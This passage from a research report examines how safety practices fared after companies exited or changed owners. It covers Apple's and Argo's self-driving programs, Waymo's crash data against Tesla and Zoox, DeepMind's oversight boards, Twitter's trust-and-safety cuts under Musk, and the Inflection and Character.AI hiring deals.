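Staff could raise concerns at any time, and any concern escalated to a higher level could ground the fleet. An independent team planned the tests for new software, and engineers replayed events from the road to see how an update would have handled them. Apple also surveyed its safety drivers anonymously about their mental and physical workload.

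Uber's unit also had sensible written rules before the Tempe crash. Apple's document gives no figures for miles driven, crashes or concerns raised, and 9to5Mac's *Apple publishes brief overview of its 'approach to autonomous driving system safety'* called it "inherently vague". Apple was aiming for driverless operation, but the document's hazard analysis assumed that a safety driver would always be present. The document therefore does not explain how Apple would have shown that a car was safe without one.

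The few available numbers come from California, which requires companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, when the software stops driving or a person takes over. In 2018, Apple's cars averaged 1.1 miles between disengagements and Waymo's averaged 11,154, according to iClarified's *Apple Releases Whitepaper Detailing Its Approach to Automated Driving System Safety* (2019).

The 10,000-fold gap in disengagement rates probably means that Apple's software was much less capable than Waymo's, but not that Waymo's cars were 10,000 times safer. A company that tells its drivers to take over whenever they have a doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, and Apple let either person in the car end automated driving. Difficult roads also raise the number. Apple's cars had been in only two accidents by then, and a human was driving in one of them, according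 to Cult of Mac. A car that hands over control every mile can have a good safety record because humans do much of the driving.

### The cost of secrecy

Apple cancelled its car project in February 2024. Later that year it gave up its California testing permit, which ended its duty to file disengagement reports.

Other developers could learn much less from Apple than from Uber's unit, which published its safety case framework and was the subject of a federal investigation. Apple's workload surveys, for example, might have shown how long a person can supervise a self-driving car before losing concentration. That would have helped anyone designing a system like BlueCruise, but the 2019 document doesn't include the results. If Apple found that a particular sensor failed in low sun, its competitors may have had to discover this on public roads.

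Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the industry lost anything important when Apple cancelled the car. Apple's safety practice might have been excellent, or it might have been ordinary and looked good because each car had two attentive people in it. Former employees could take their general skills elsewhere, as Kenner did when he left Apple years before the cancellation. But confidentiality agreements usually prevent engineers from sharing test results and internal documents.

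### Splitting a team or reassigning it

Argo's staff went to different employers, but many of them kept working on automated driving. Many of Apple's car staff stayed at the company and moved to other work. The table gives the likely state of each part of the two companies' safety practices. The entries for data and norms are the least certain because they depend mostly on what happened inside the companies.

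| Part | Argo AI | Apple's car project |
|---|---|---|
| People | About a third went to Ford or Volkswagen, some to Stack AV | Many stayed at Apple but moved to AI |
| Data | Some may have reached Ford or Volkswagen; Ford's new sensors limit its value | Apple may still have it, but has no car to use it on |
| Written methods | Software tools survived at Ford and fleet systems at Volkswagen; the cyclist guidelines are public | The 2019 document is public; internal methods may survive unused |
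| Norms | Most likely to survive in Volkswagen's operations team and at Stack AV | The power to ground the fleet ended with the fleet |
| Legal duties | Argo's testing duties ended; Ford and Volkswagen have their own | Testing duties ended with the permit |

A few methods from Apple's car project could be useful in its AI work. An engineer who used to replay old road incidents on new driving software could collect a chatbot's past failures and test every new version on them. Releasing an update to a few users first is much like sending it to a few test cars. But expertise in unintended braking is of little use on a language model, and managers may not think of a former car engineer as a safety specialist.

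Apple promised to collect only the data its self-driving work needed, which also gives it a reason to delete the recordings now that the work has stopped. If Apple deletes them, the project could not restart where it left off.

Splitting a team does a different kind of damage, because some knowledge is only useful when two people combine it. Suppose one Argo engineer designed a braking test and another knew how to interpret the results. If Argo's staff had dispersed at random in the proportions above, the chance that both went to the same one of the three companies would be about 8%. The true chance is probably higher, since companies often hire whole groups. At Apple, both could have stayed with the company, and at Kim's average rate for ordinary hires, the chance that both were still there three years later would be about one in five. If they were, Apple could put them back on a car project,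 although neither would have run the test for three years.

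## Road safety records and conduct of the companies that remained

When Apple cancelled its car in February 2024, Waymo was the only company in the United States carrying the public in cars with nobody at the wheel. Cruise's driverless cars had been off the road since the San Francisco crash of October 2023, and Tesla and Zoox had not yet opened to the public. Under most of the economic models, a company is more careful when it has fewer rivals. If so, Waymo should have been most careful in this period and less careful once Tesla and Zoox arrived. Waymo publishes enough data for a rough test.

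### How many companies carried passengers

The table covers ride-hailing companies that carried members of the public with no employee in the car. It excludes small shuttle trials and employee-only rides, such as Argo's driverless tests in 2022.

| End of | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | Waymo, Cruise |
| 2023 | 1 | Waymo (Cruise stopped in October) |
| 2024 | 1 | Waymo |
| 2025 | 2 | Waymo, Zoox |
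| November 2026 | 3 | Waymo, Zoox, Tesla |

Of the four big exits, only Cruise's changed this count, and it did so 14 months before General Motors ended the funding.

Zoox opened free driverless rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 but could not charge for them until NHTSA exempted it from some vehicle rules in July 2026, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026). Axios (2025) still listed Zoox among companies at the testing stage in November 2025, so a stricter count for that year would include only one company.

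Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, as Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) described. A year later, the service was running without observers in Austin, Houston and Dallas, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026).

The number may soon rise again. Gil (2026) reported in *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* that Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the start-up Nuro planned to open a joint service in the San Francisco Bay Area before the end of 2026.

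### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its own researchers compare its crashes with those of human drivers in the same five areas (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta) and post the results on a public data hub. The figures below are crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
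|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row amounts to about three Waymo crashes where average human drivers would have had 58.

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes using police records. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo paid for this work, but its researchers have published the methods in a peer-reviewed journal, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

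The comparison covers ordinary streets but leaves out freeways and the cities Waymo opened in 2026, both of which matter for judging a fast expansion.

The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers. Researchers led by Eric Teoh reviewed 736 crashes that self-driving companies had reported between 2021 and 2024, and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places.

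IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. It also found that Waymo's rate for all police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo lists IIHS as a safety research partner, so IIHS is not entirely independent, but it had no obvious reason to favour a robotaxi company.

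Waymo also had fewer insurance claims than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment.

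*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines what kinds of crashes driverless cars have rather than how many, so it doesn't need mileage data. Jang, who lists no institution, used a language model to sort federal crash reports from all operators into standard types. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This suggests that driverless cars are good at not hitting the vehicle ahead, though a company's cars could do this well and still crash too often in other ways.

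### Why the industry average can mislead

Because of the selection problem, Cruise's exit could have lowered the industry's average crash rate even if nobody drove better. The size of the drop depends on how far each company drives. Suppose one company has 1 crash per million miles over 9 million miles, and another has 4 per million over 1 million miles. Together they have 13 crashes in 10 million miles, an average of 1.3 per million miles. If the second company leaves, the average drops to 1.0, an apparent improvement of 23%, though the first company drives as before.

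The opposite happens when a company enters. Suppose the first company improves to 0.9 crashes per million miles over 9 million miles, and a newcomer drives 3 million miles at a rate of 3 crashes per million. Together they have 17.1 crashes in 12 million miles, or about 1.4 per million. The average has risen by more than 40% since before the newcomer arrived, even though the first company has become safer.

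Researchers could correct for this if they knew each company's mileage, but IIHS reports that only Waymo supplies it. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles but could not calculate a crash rate. Jang found another problem in the same federal data. Waymo's reports of driverless crashes list no driver or operator, while Cruise's list a remote operator. An analyst who counted only crashes with no operator would find 456 between 2021 and 2024, 455 of them Waymo's. Cruise would appear to have had no driverless crashes, so its exit would appear to have had no effect.

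### Comparing Waymo with itself

Following one company over time avoids distortion from changes in the mix of companies. Waymo's hub gives an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Judging by its other published totals, Waymo had probably reached that mileage by early 2025. By June 2026 it had about 80 such crashes in 271.3 million miles, which leaves about 46 in the most recent 200 million miles.

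Waymo's rate of airbag crashes fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding easier cities doesn't explain it either, because Austin and Atlanta account for only about a tenth of the miles. Part of the drop might come from a change in counting, since Waymo (2025) has revised its methods between releases.

Waymo's cars crashed less often as competition returned, which does not fit well with the theory that fewer rivals bring more caution. The earlier period, Waymo's first 71 million miles, includes all the time it spent as the only driverless service up to early 2025, while the later period covers the arrival of Zoox and Tesla. The earlier period also includes years when Waymo competed with Cruise, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no sign that new rivals made Waymo's cars more dangerous.

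Waymo did not slow its expansion when it was alone, either. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Its published totals imply that its monthly driverless mileage rose from nearly 5 million in the second half of 2024 to 10 million in 2025 and 17 million in the first half of 2026.

The time Waymo spends on each stage of opening a city would be better evidence of its care than how fast it grows, since a company that opens a city after two years of testing may be more careful than one that stays small and tests little. IIHS dates Waymo's public service from 2022 in San Francisco and 2023 in Los Angeles, while Claims Journal's *Driverless Future Gains Momentum With Global Robotaxi Deployments* (2025) gives June 2024 and November 2024. The dates probably differ because IIHS counted from the first limited rides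 and Claims Journal from the opening to everyone. If so, Waymo ran limited service for one to two years in each city, mostly before anyone knew Cruise would not return.

### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla and Zoox have driven far less than Waymo, and a clean record over a short distance is weak evidence of safety. A company with a true rate of 3 serious-injury crashes per million miles would still have about a 5% chance of completing its first million miles without one. A clean first million miles therefore doesn't rule out a rate of about 3 per million at the usual 95% standard. That is about 14 times the rate for human drivers in Waymo's data, which is 0.21 per million miles.

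Waymo's first million driverless miles were too few to show whether its collision rate was higher or lower than that of human drivers. Waymo (2023) reported two police-reportable collisions in those miles, but the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per million. The IIHS results imply a human rate of about 4 per million, which falls within that range.

A company needs to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show, with the same confidence, that it has fewer of them than human drivers. Tesla had 69 robotaxis registered in Texas in June 2026, up from 42 two weeks earlier, according to Axios. If each drove as far as an average Waymo, about 1,100 miles a week, the 69 cars would need three and a half years to cover that distance. A larger fleet would get there sooner but would expose more people to an unproven system.

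Tesla has since put the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into service. It had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Without the mileage, that number cannot show whether the car is dangerous. Companies also have to report minor contacts that most people would never report to the police. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported crashes in its main cities changed no vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph.

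Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues that crashes among Tesla's robotaxis are growing faster than the miles they drive. The claim comes from a newsletter critical of Tesla, and other researchers cannot check it properly until Tesla shares its driverless mileage with them, as Waymo does.

Zoox does not disclose how many rides it gives, according to INDmoney, and IIHS had no mileage data for it. IIHS counted ten police-reportable Zoox crashes between 2021 and 2024, most of them before the public could ride. Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles in May 2025, after one of them collided with a car in Las Vegas.

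| | Waymo | Tesla's robotaxis | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles available to researchers | 271.3 million to June 2026 | None | None |
| Injury crashes compared with human drivers | 82% fewer | Unknown | Unknown |
| Size | 4,488 vehicles in 15 cities | 69 cars registered in Texas in June 2026; Cybercabs added later | Paid rides in Las Vegas; free rides or testing elsewhere |
| Federal action in 2026 | Two recalls; inquiry into an earlier recall | Investigation of the Cybercab | Exemption with extra reporting |

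Tesla and Zoox took different routes to putting cars without human controls on the road. Zoox asked NHTSA for an exemption and received permission to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. In return, it must report more, including when its vehicles stop where they shouldn't (Roy, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*). Tesla itself certified that the Cybercab met the federal rules. NHTSA opened an investigation almost as soon as the car was on the streets and is reviewing the data behind the certification (Holt, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets*).

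In June 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into a crash involving Tesla's driver assistance. A Tesla using an automated driving feature hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman inside, the Associated Press reported in *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). The car was not a robotaxi, so the death should not be counted when comparing Tesla's robotaxis with Waymo's.

### School buses and closed lanes

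Crash rates also exclude dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo updated its software and recalled 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson (2026) in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. Such a recall is usually a software update, so owners or operators don't have to bring the cars in.

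The fix did not fully work, as Waymo's cars were still passing stopped buses a year later. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem, and said that most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the update in November 2025 (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because Waymo had probably driven more miles in the year after it than in all the years before. Waymo reported no collisions, so these incidents do not appear in its crash rates.

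On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped Waymo's freeway rides in the state.

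Days later, Waymo issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other concerned police officers' hand signals. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* adds that Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

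Waymo's cars have become less likely to be in a serious crash, but they have repeatedly broken rules that protect children, road workers and police. Other companies may have similar problems, since NHTSA's head wrote to the whole industry in July 2026 about driverless cars getting in the way of emergency services.

### Competition or something else?

A company might become more careful because it has fewer rivals, its technology has improved, regulators are watching, or it has learned from another company's accident. Cruise's crash in October 2023 makes these causes hard to separate. After the crash, the industry lost a competitor, California showed that it would suspend a permit, and other developers learned that a car must be able to recognise a person underneath it.

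December 2024 is a better date to study because Cruise's driverless cars were already off the road, so the main change was that Waymo no longer had to expect them back. If competition with Cruise had been making Waymo hurry, Waymo could now have spent longer on testing before opening each city. Instead, it drove about twice as many miles a month in 2025 as in late 2024. But Waymo probably never expected to go long without a competitor. When General Motors pulled out, Mathews reported that Tesla was already testing in San Francisco and talking about its own robotaxi business.

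A stronger test would compare cities. Tesla competes with Waymo in Austin but, as of June 2026, had no driverless service in Atlanta. A researcher could check whether, after Tesla arrived in Austin, Waymo shortened its testing more, expanded its service area faster or accepted more incidents before pausing there than in Atlanta. So far, Waymo's rates of airbag crashes are similar in the two cities, at 0.24 per million miles in Austin and 0.23 in Atlanta. But these rates are based on about five crashes in Austin and about two in Atlanta, and Tesla's fleet is so small that Waymo may hardly have noticed it.

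Better technology would produce a different pattern. If new software avoids more collisions than the old when engineers replay the same recordings, slower expansion or more cautious operating rules cannot explain the improvement. The improvement should also appear in every city at about the same time as the update. Even this test would not rule out an indirect effect of competition, which could still influence how much a company spends on such improvements.

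Comparing Waymo with Tesla cannot settle the matter, because their technology differs. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) explains that Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar, while Tesla relies on cameras alone. If Tesla turned out to have more crashes, the cause could be its sensors, its later start or its attitude to risk.

Researchers could detect the effect of regulation by looking for changes that stop at a state border. For instance, if Waymo tested longer in California after a new state rule but not in Arizona, the rule would be the likely cause. If companies were instead learning from an accident, the changes should appear in the function that failed, and at companies that do not compete with each other. If truck developers such as Aurora also changed how their vehicles behave after a collision in late 2023, competition for robotaxi passengers could not be the reason. These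 comparisons would require dated records of such changes, which developers rarely publish.

### When new rivals arrived

Waymo's expansion sped up as Zoox and Tesla entered. Waymo took more than four years to open its first three cities. It operated without drivers in five cities in November 2025, 11 in June 2026 and 15 in November 2026. INDmoney reports that Waymo is aiming for more than a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, about twice as many as in June.

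It is much less clear that the new rivals were the reason. By November 2025, when Zoox was offering free rides and Tesla still had staff in its cars, Waymo had already announced 15 more markets. Launches take a long time to prepare, so Waymo must have planned many of these while it was the only driverless service. Its safety record was also good enough by then to justify growing faster.

Competition does not seem to have changed how much Waymo discloses. Waymo opened its data hub in September 2024, according to *Waymo Safety Methodology*, when it had no driverless rival, and was still updating it in 2026, when it had two. A company with a good safety record has reason to publish it whether or not it has rivals. Tesla and Zoox have not given researchers their own mileage data, so more competition has not made the industry more open.

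The entrants behaved differently from each other. Tesla removed its observers within a year of launching and then introduced a car with no controls. Zoox gave free rides for almost a year before charging, because regulators required it to wait. It is still adding cities in stages. Its Los Angeles service began in November 2026 with employees and their families and friends, according to TrustList's *Zoox robotaxis start driving in Los Angeles, beginning in Santa Monica*. Both companies faced the same dominant rival, so its presence cannot explain most of the differences between them.

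Waymo's response to California's freeway ban is the best recent example of restraint under competition. The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, even though it was competing with Tesla in at least one of those cities. It may have acted out of concern for safety, or because it had seen what happened to Cruise after a dispute with the department that issued the order.

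## Acquisitions and reorganisations at AI and internet companies

Waymo kept the same owner while its rivals left and new ones arrived. Several AI and internet companies instead changed owners, or lost their leaders to a bigger firm, while facing about as many competitors as before. Their records are therefore mostly evidence about the effects of ownership, and the relevant comparison is of their safety staff, outside oversight and public promises before and after the change.

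### The ethics board at DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. The Information reported at the time that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. Google did not publish the board's membership or decisions. In 2024 *TIME* reported that DeepMind's founders had also secured Google's promise never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. In 2019 the Economist's magazine *1843* had described a confidential agreement that would put the board in control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. Such an agreement would be stronger than a public promise, but its confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking whether Google complies.

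DeepMind then spent years negotiating for more independence. In April 2021 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff that the talks had failed, according to Fudzilla (2021). He also said that an ethics board consisting mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. One member was Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google, and DeepMind's chief operating officer was about to join. These people knew the technology well but all worked for the owner. Seven years after the sale, DeepMind had an internal review board, but there was no public sign of an independent one.

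### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind's health division had much stronger outside oversight for a while. DeepMind founded the division in February 2016 to work with British hospitals and appointed a panel of independent reviewers at the same time. The division's main product was Streams, an app that alerted doctors and nurses to patients with signs of kidney injury.

DeepMind Health's independent reviewers did not have to sign confidentiality agreements. They could commission experts of their choice at DeepMind's expense, and their only obligation was to publish an annual report, according to DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018). They commissioned a legal opinion on the use of patient data and a security review. The security review found minor weaknesses, which DeepMind began to fix.

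The panel still depended on the company it was reviewing, and although it could embarrass DeepMind, it could not stop a project. DeepMind's head of applied AI had the final decision on new members, and DeepMind asked for five working days' notice of anything the panel published outside its annual report. In *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, Suleyman and King (2017) said DeepMind had given the reviewers "full access". But some members questioned their access to information and the power of their recommendations, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

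In June 2018 the panel anticipated what would happen to DeepMind's promises. It asked what would prevent Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, from ordering the health division to break a promise, and how much a new chief executive could change. Much of the panel's work concerned ethical commitments that went beyond the law, and it recommended that DeepMind find ways to make these reliable even if the leaders changed or the owners intervened.

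Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. Research Professional News reported that the panel would close as a result. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* quoted the explanation that the panel was set up to govern a British entity and that the unit would now be part of something global. That is a reason to redesign the panel, perhaps with members from other countries, but not an obvious reason to end it. Aurora, by contrast, kept all six of the outside advisers to Uber's self-driving unit. Both buyers could choose whether to keep the advisers, whose positions depended on the goodwill of whoever ran the company.

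The hospitals' contracts, which limited what DeepMind could do with patient data, lasted better because Google had to persuade each hospital to sign a new one. About ten months after the announcement, five hospital trusts had agreed and one, Yeovil, had declined, according to ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*. Yeovil said it did not need Streams. A hospital could therefore refuse to deal with the new owner, but the reviewers had no contract that gave them a say in the transfer.

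Whether DeepMind broke its best-known promise depends on how one reads it. Suleyman had said that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", and gave DeepMind's autonomy from Google as the reason to trust this. After the move, the hospitals still controlled the data and Google could use it only to improve care. But the app was now a Google product, run by Google staff. Even if the new contracts protected patients equally well, the autonomy Suleyman had cited no longer existed.

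### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023, Google combined its two large AI research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. The merger mainly changed who managed the research, since no independent company disappeared and OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing with Google. Google DeepMind announced that a new Scientific Board would oversee the unit's research progress and direction, which is a different job from checking its safety on behalf of the public.

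The number of safety staff before and after the merger is hard to compare because Google never gave a clear starting figure. In May 2021, two years before the merger, it promised to double its AI ethics research staff. A researcher who had worked in that area said in Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) that this "definitely hasn't happened", while a Google vice president said the teams were still growing, but neither gave a number.

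Google DeepMind's researchers on the safety and alignment of AGI wrote in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling in about 20 months. Some of the new members may have come from elsewhere in Google, and the rest of the organisation may have grown as well. Still, this is evidence that the merger of DeepMind and Brain did not severely weaken safety research. In May 2024, Google DeepMind also published a framework for testing its models for dangerous capabilities, which neither DeepMind nor Brain had done before the merger.

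Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but removed that language from its published principles in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Google to reconsider.

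Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned over Google's military deal, describes how little staff could do about it in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). In January 2026 he began trying to end Google's work for US immigration agencies, then turned to the military deal. He sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal that set out contract terms and ways to oversee them. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but Google signed the deal without adopting the proposal. Turner also helped organise a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, which collected about 250 signatures in a day or two. This is one participant's account, and Turner chose not to quote private conversations, so readers cannot check what the executives told him.

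Turner's tactics also bear on the theory that rival employers give safety staff more leverage. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but might listen if ten hard-to-replace people were ready to leave. Such people had plenty of other employers to choose from. In one week in June 2026, a Nobel laureate left Google DeepMind for Anthropic and one of the leaders of Gemini left for OpenAI. But staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of poaching, frustration at falling behind and the chance to own shares in a company about to go public. A competitive job market makes it easier to resign in protest, but it also leads people with no complaint about safety to leave.

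Pressure from the government and from rivals willing to sign explains the timing of Google's military deal better than its purchase of DeepMind in 2014 or the merger in 2023. OpenAI, which had not been acquired, signed a similar deal, as did xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Ownership still mattered because it determined who could refuse. If DeepMind had won the independence it sought until 2021, Hassabis might have been able to make the decision, though OpenAI's example suggests that an independent company might have signed too.

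DeepMind became more closely integrated into Google in August 2026. Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman, and the person who took over daily operations reports directly to Google's chief executive. Three engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Some London staff had already begun trying to unionise in May, partly because of the weapons pledge. A union could give them a collective voice that their petitions lacked, but Google has declined to recognise it voluntarily.

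### Twitter's safety staff after the sale

Twitter is the clearest case of a new owner reducing a safety practice. Elon Musk bought the company in late October 2022. No competitor disappeared, so weaker competition cannot explain any change in Twitter's safety work.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used its legal powers to make X Corp., as Twitter's owner was by then called, supply the numbers. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) compares the day before the takeover with a date seven months later. eSafety found that X Corp.'s first answers did not comply with the legal notice, and X Corp. later filled some of the gaps. "Trust and safety" is the internet industry's term for the work of protecting users from abuse, fraud and other harm.

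| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| All trust and safety staff, with contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Content moderators employed directly | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

The overall cut of 30% was uneven. Contract moderators, who review individual posts, mostly stayed. If the total includes all moderators, the number of other trust and safety staff fell 63%, from 1,342 to 493. Engineers build the tools that find abuse automatically and sort reports for moderators. A platform can run on existing tools for some time, so the effect of losing four-fifths of those engineers might not appear in the first few months.

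Twitter's median time to respond to a report of hateful conduct had already risen from 10 hours to 12 for tweets, and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. Twitter had no automated tools for finding hate in direct messages, so a user who received threats there depended entirely on somebody reading the report.

Moderators' decisions changed much less. Twitter upheld 0.86% of the reports of hateful conduct it received in Australia before the sale and 0.75% afterwards. eSafety saw no significant difference in how Twitter treated the reports. Each period had more than 800,000 reports, so the fall is unlikely to be chance, but users may have been reporting different things. In the later, shorter period, Twitter received about 23% more reports per day and upheld slightly more per day, 29 compared with 27.

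Twitter disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside experts, in December 2022 and did not replace it. Elon Musk, the company's new owner, had announced in October that a council with diverse views would meet before Twitter made any major decision about content or let banned users return. Twitter began a general amnesty in November anyway. It told the Australian regulator eSafety that it had reinstated 6,103 accounts, which eSafety took to be Australian, including 194 that Twitter had suspended for hateful conduct. Twitter said it assessed the risk of each account but did not monitor the returning users more closely than other users.

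The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, estimated that weekly antisemitic tweets in English rose from 6,204 to 12,762 after the sale. Staff cuts may have contributed, but so might the amnesty, or users' belief that the new owner would tolerate more hate. X Corp. argued that the number of posts matters less than how many people see them, and said that posts it labelled as hateful reached 81% fewer people than ordinary ones. Independent researchers would need the company's viewing data to check that figure.

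A proper difference-in-differences study would compare Twitter with platforms that did not change owners, because other companies, including Meta, were also laying off staff that winter. But Twitter's cuts were much deeper. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that the whole workforce had shrunk from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, a fall of roughly 80%. The safety engineering team therefore shrank by about the same proportion as the whole company. Musk needed to save money and also wanted looser rules on speech, and the staff figures do not show how much each motive contributed to the cuts. Few buyers have both motives, so Twitter shows how quickly an owner can dismantle a safety practice, but not how often owners do it.

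### Companies whose leaders left

In a hiring-and-licensing deal, a larger firm hires a start-up's leading staff and pays to use its technology, but does not buy the company. The start-up keeps its users, contracts and legal liabilities, while the people who know the product best go to work for the larger firm. General Motors, by contrast, took over both Cruise's legal entity and its engineers.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff of about 70, along with Mustafa Suleyman, who had left Google to co-found the start-up. Microsoft reportedly paid around $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection appointed a new chief executive, continued to run its chatbot, Pi, and turned to selling AI to businesses. It therefore remained responsible for Pi's users after losing most of the people who had built the chatbot.

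In July 2023, Inflection was one of seven companies to make voluntary commitments at the White House, including security testing by outsiders before a release. The commitments covered models more powerful than any then available, so much of what Inflection had promised no longer applied after its deal with Microsoft, when it was no longer trying to build such models. Microsoft had made the same commitments, so the staff who moved there were still working under them. But a commitment specific to Pi, such as a particular way of responding to a distressed user, would have had to stay with Inflection and its new staff.

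Britain's competition regulator decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team amounted to a merger. It cleared the deal in September 2024 because it found that Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to harm competition much. The inquiry did not cover who would look after Pi, Inflection's chatbot. A regulator can therefore review a merger without examining the effects of the change in staff.

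The consequences were more serious at Character.AI, where users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot they had built there. In August 2024 Google hired them back along with about 30 of Character.AI's roughly 130 employees, and reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the company's technology. Character.AI's general counsel became interim chief executive. The roughly 100 remaining employees ran a product with millions of users, many of them teenagers.

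Two months after the deal, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. He died six months before the deal, so the founders' departure could not have caused his death. The lawsuit raised the question of whether the founders and Google could leave the start-up solely responsible for the product.

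In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, including those against Google. Garcia had argued that Google contributed to the technology and knew about its dangers. In January 2026, Character.AI, the founders and Google agreed to settle her case and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether Google was liable. The same month, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI, which had kept the product, accusing it of endangering children.

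The remaining managers introduced more safeguards than the founders had. Character.AI created a separate model for teenagers in late 2024, and in November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Both changes followed the first lawsuit, which is a more likely cause than the Google deal. Still, they show that a company can improve its safety practice after losing its best-known experts, since the decision to restrict children's use of the product did not require a leading researcher.

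Google didn't keep all the expertise it had paid for, either. Shazeer, who became one of the leaders of Gemini, left for OpenAI in June 2026, 22 months after the deal. Google kept its licence and any written work he left behind, but he took his memory of what had gone wrong at Character.AI to OpenAI.
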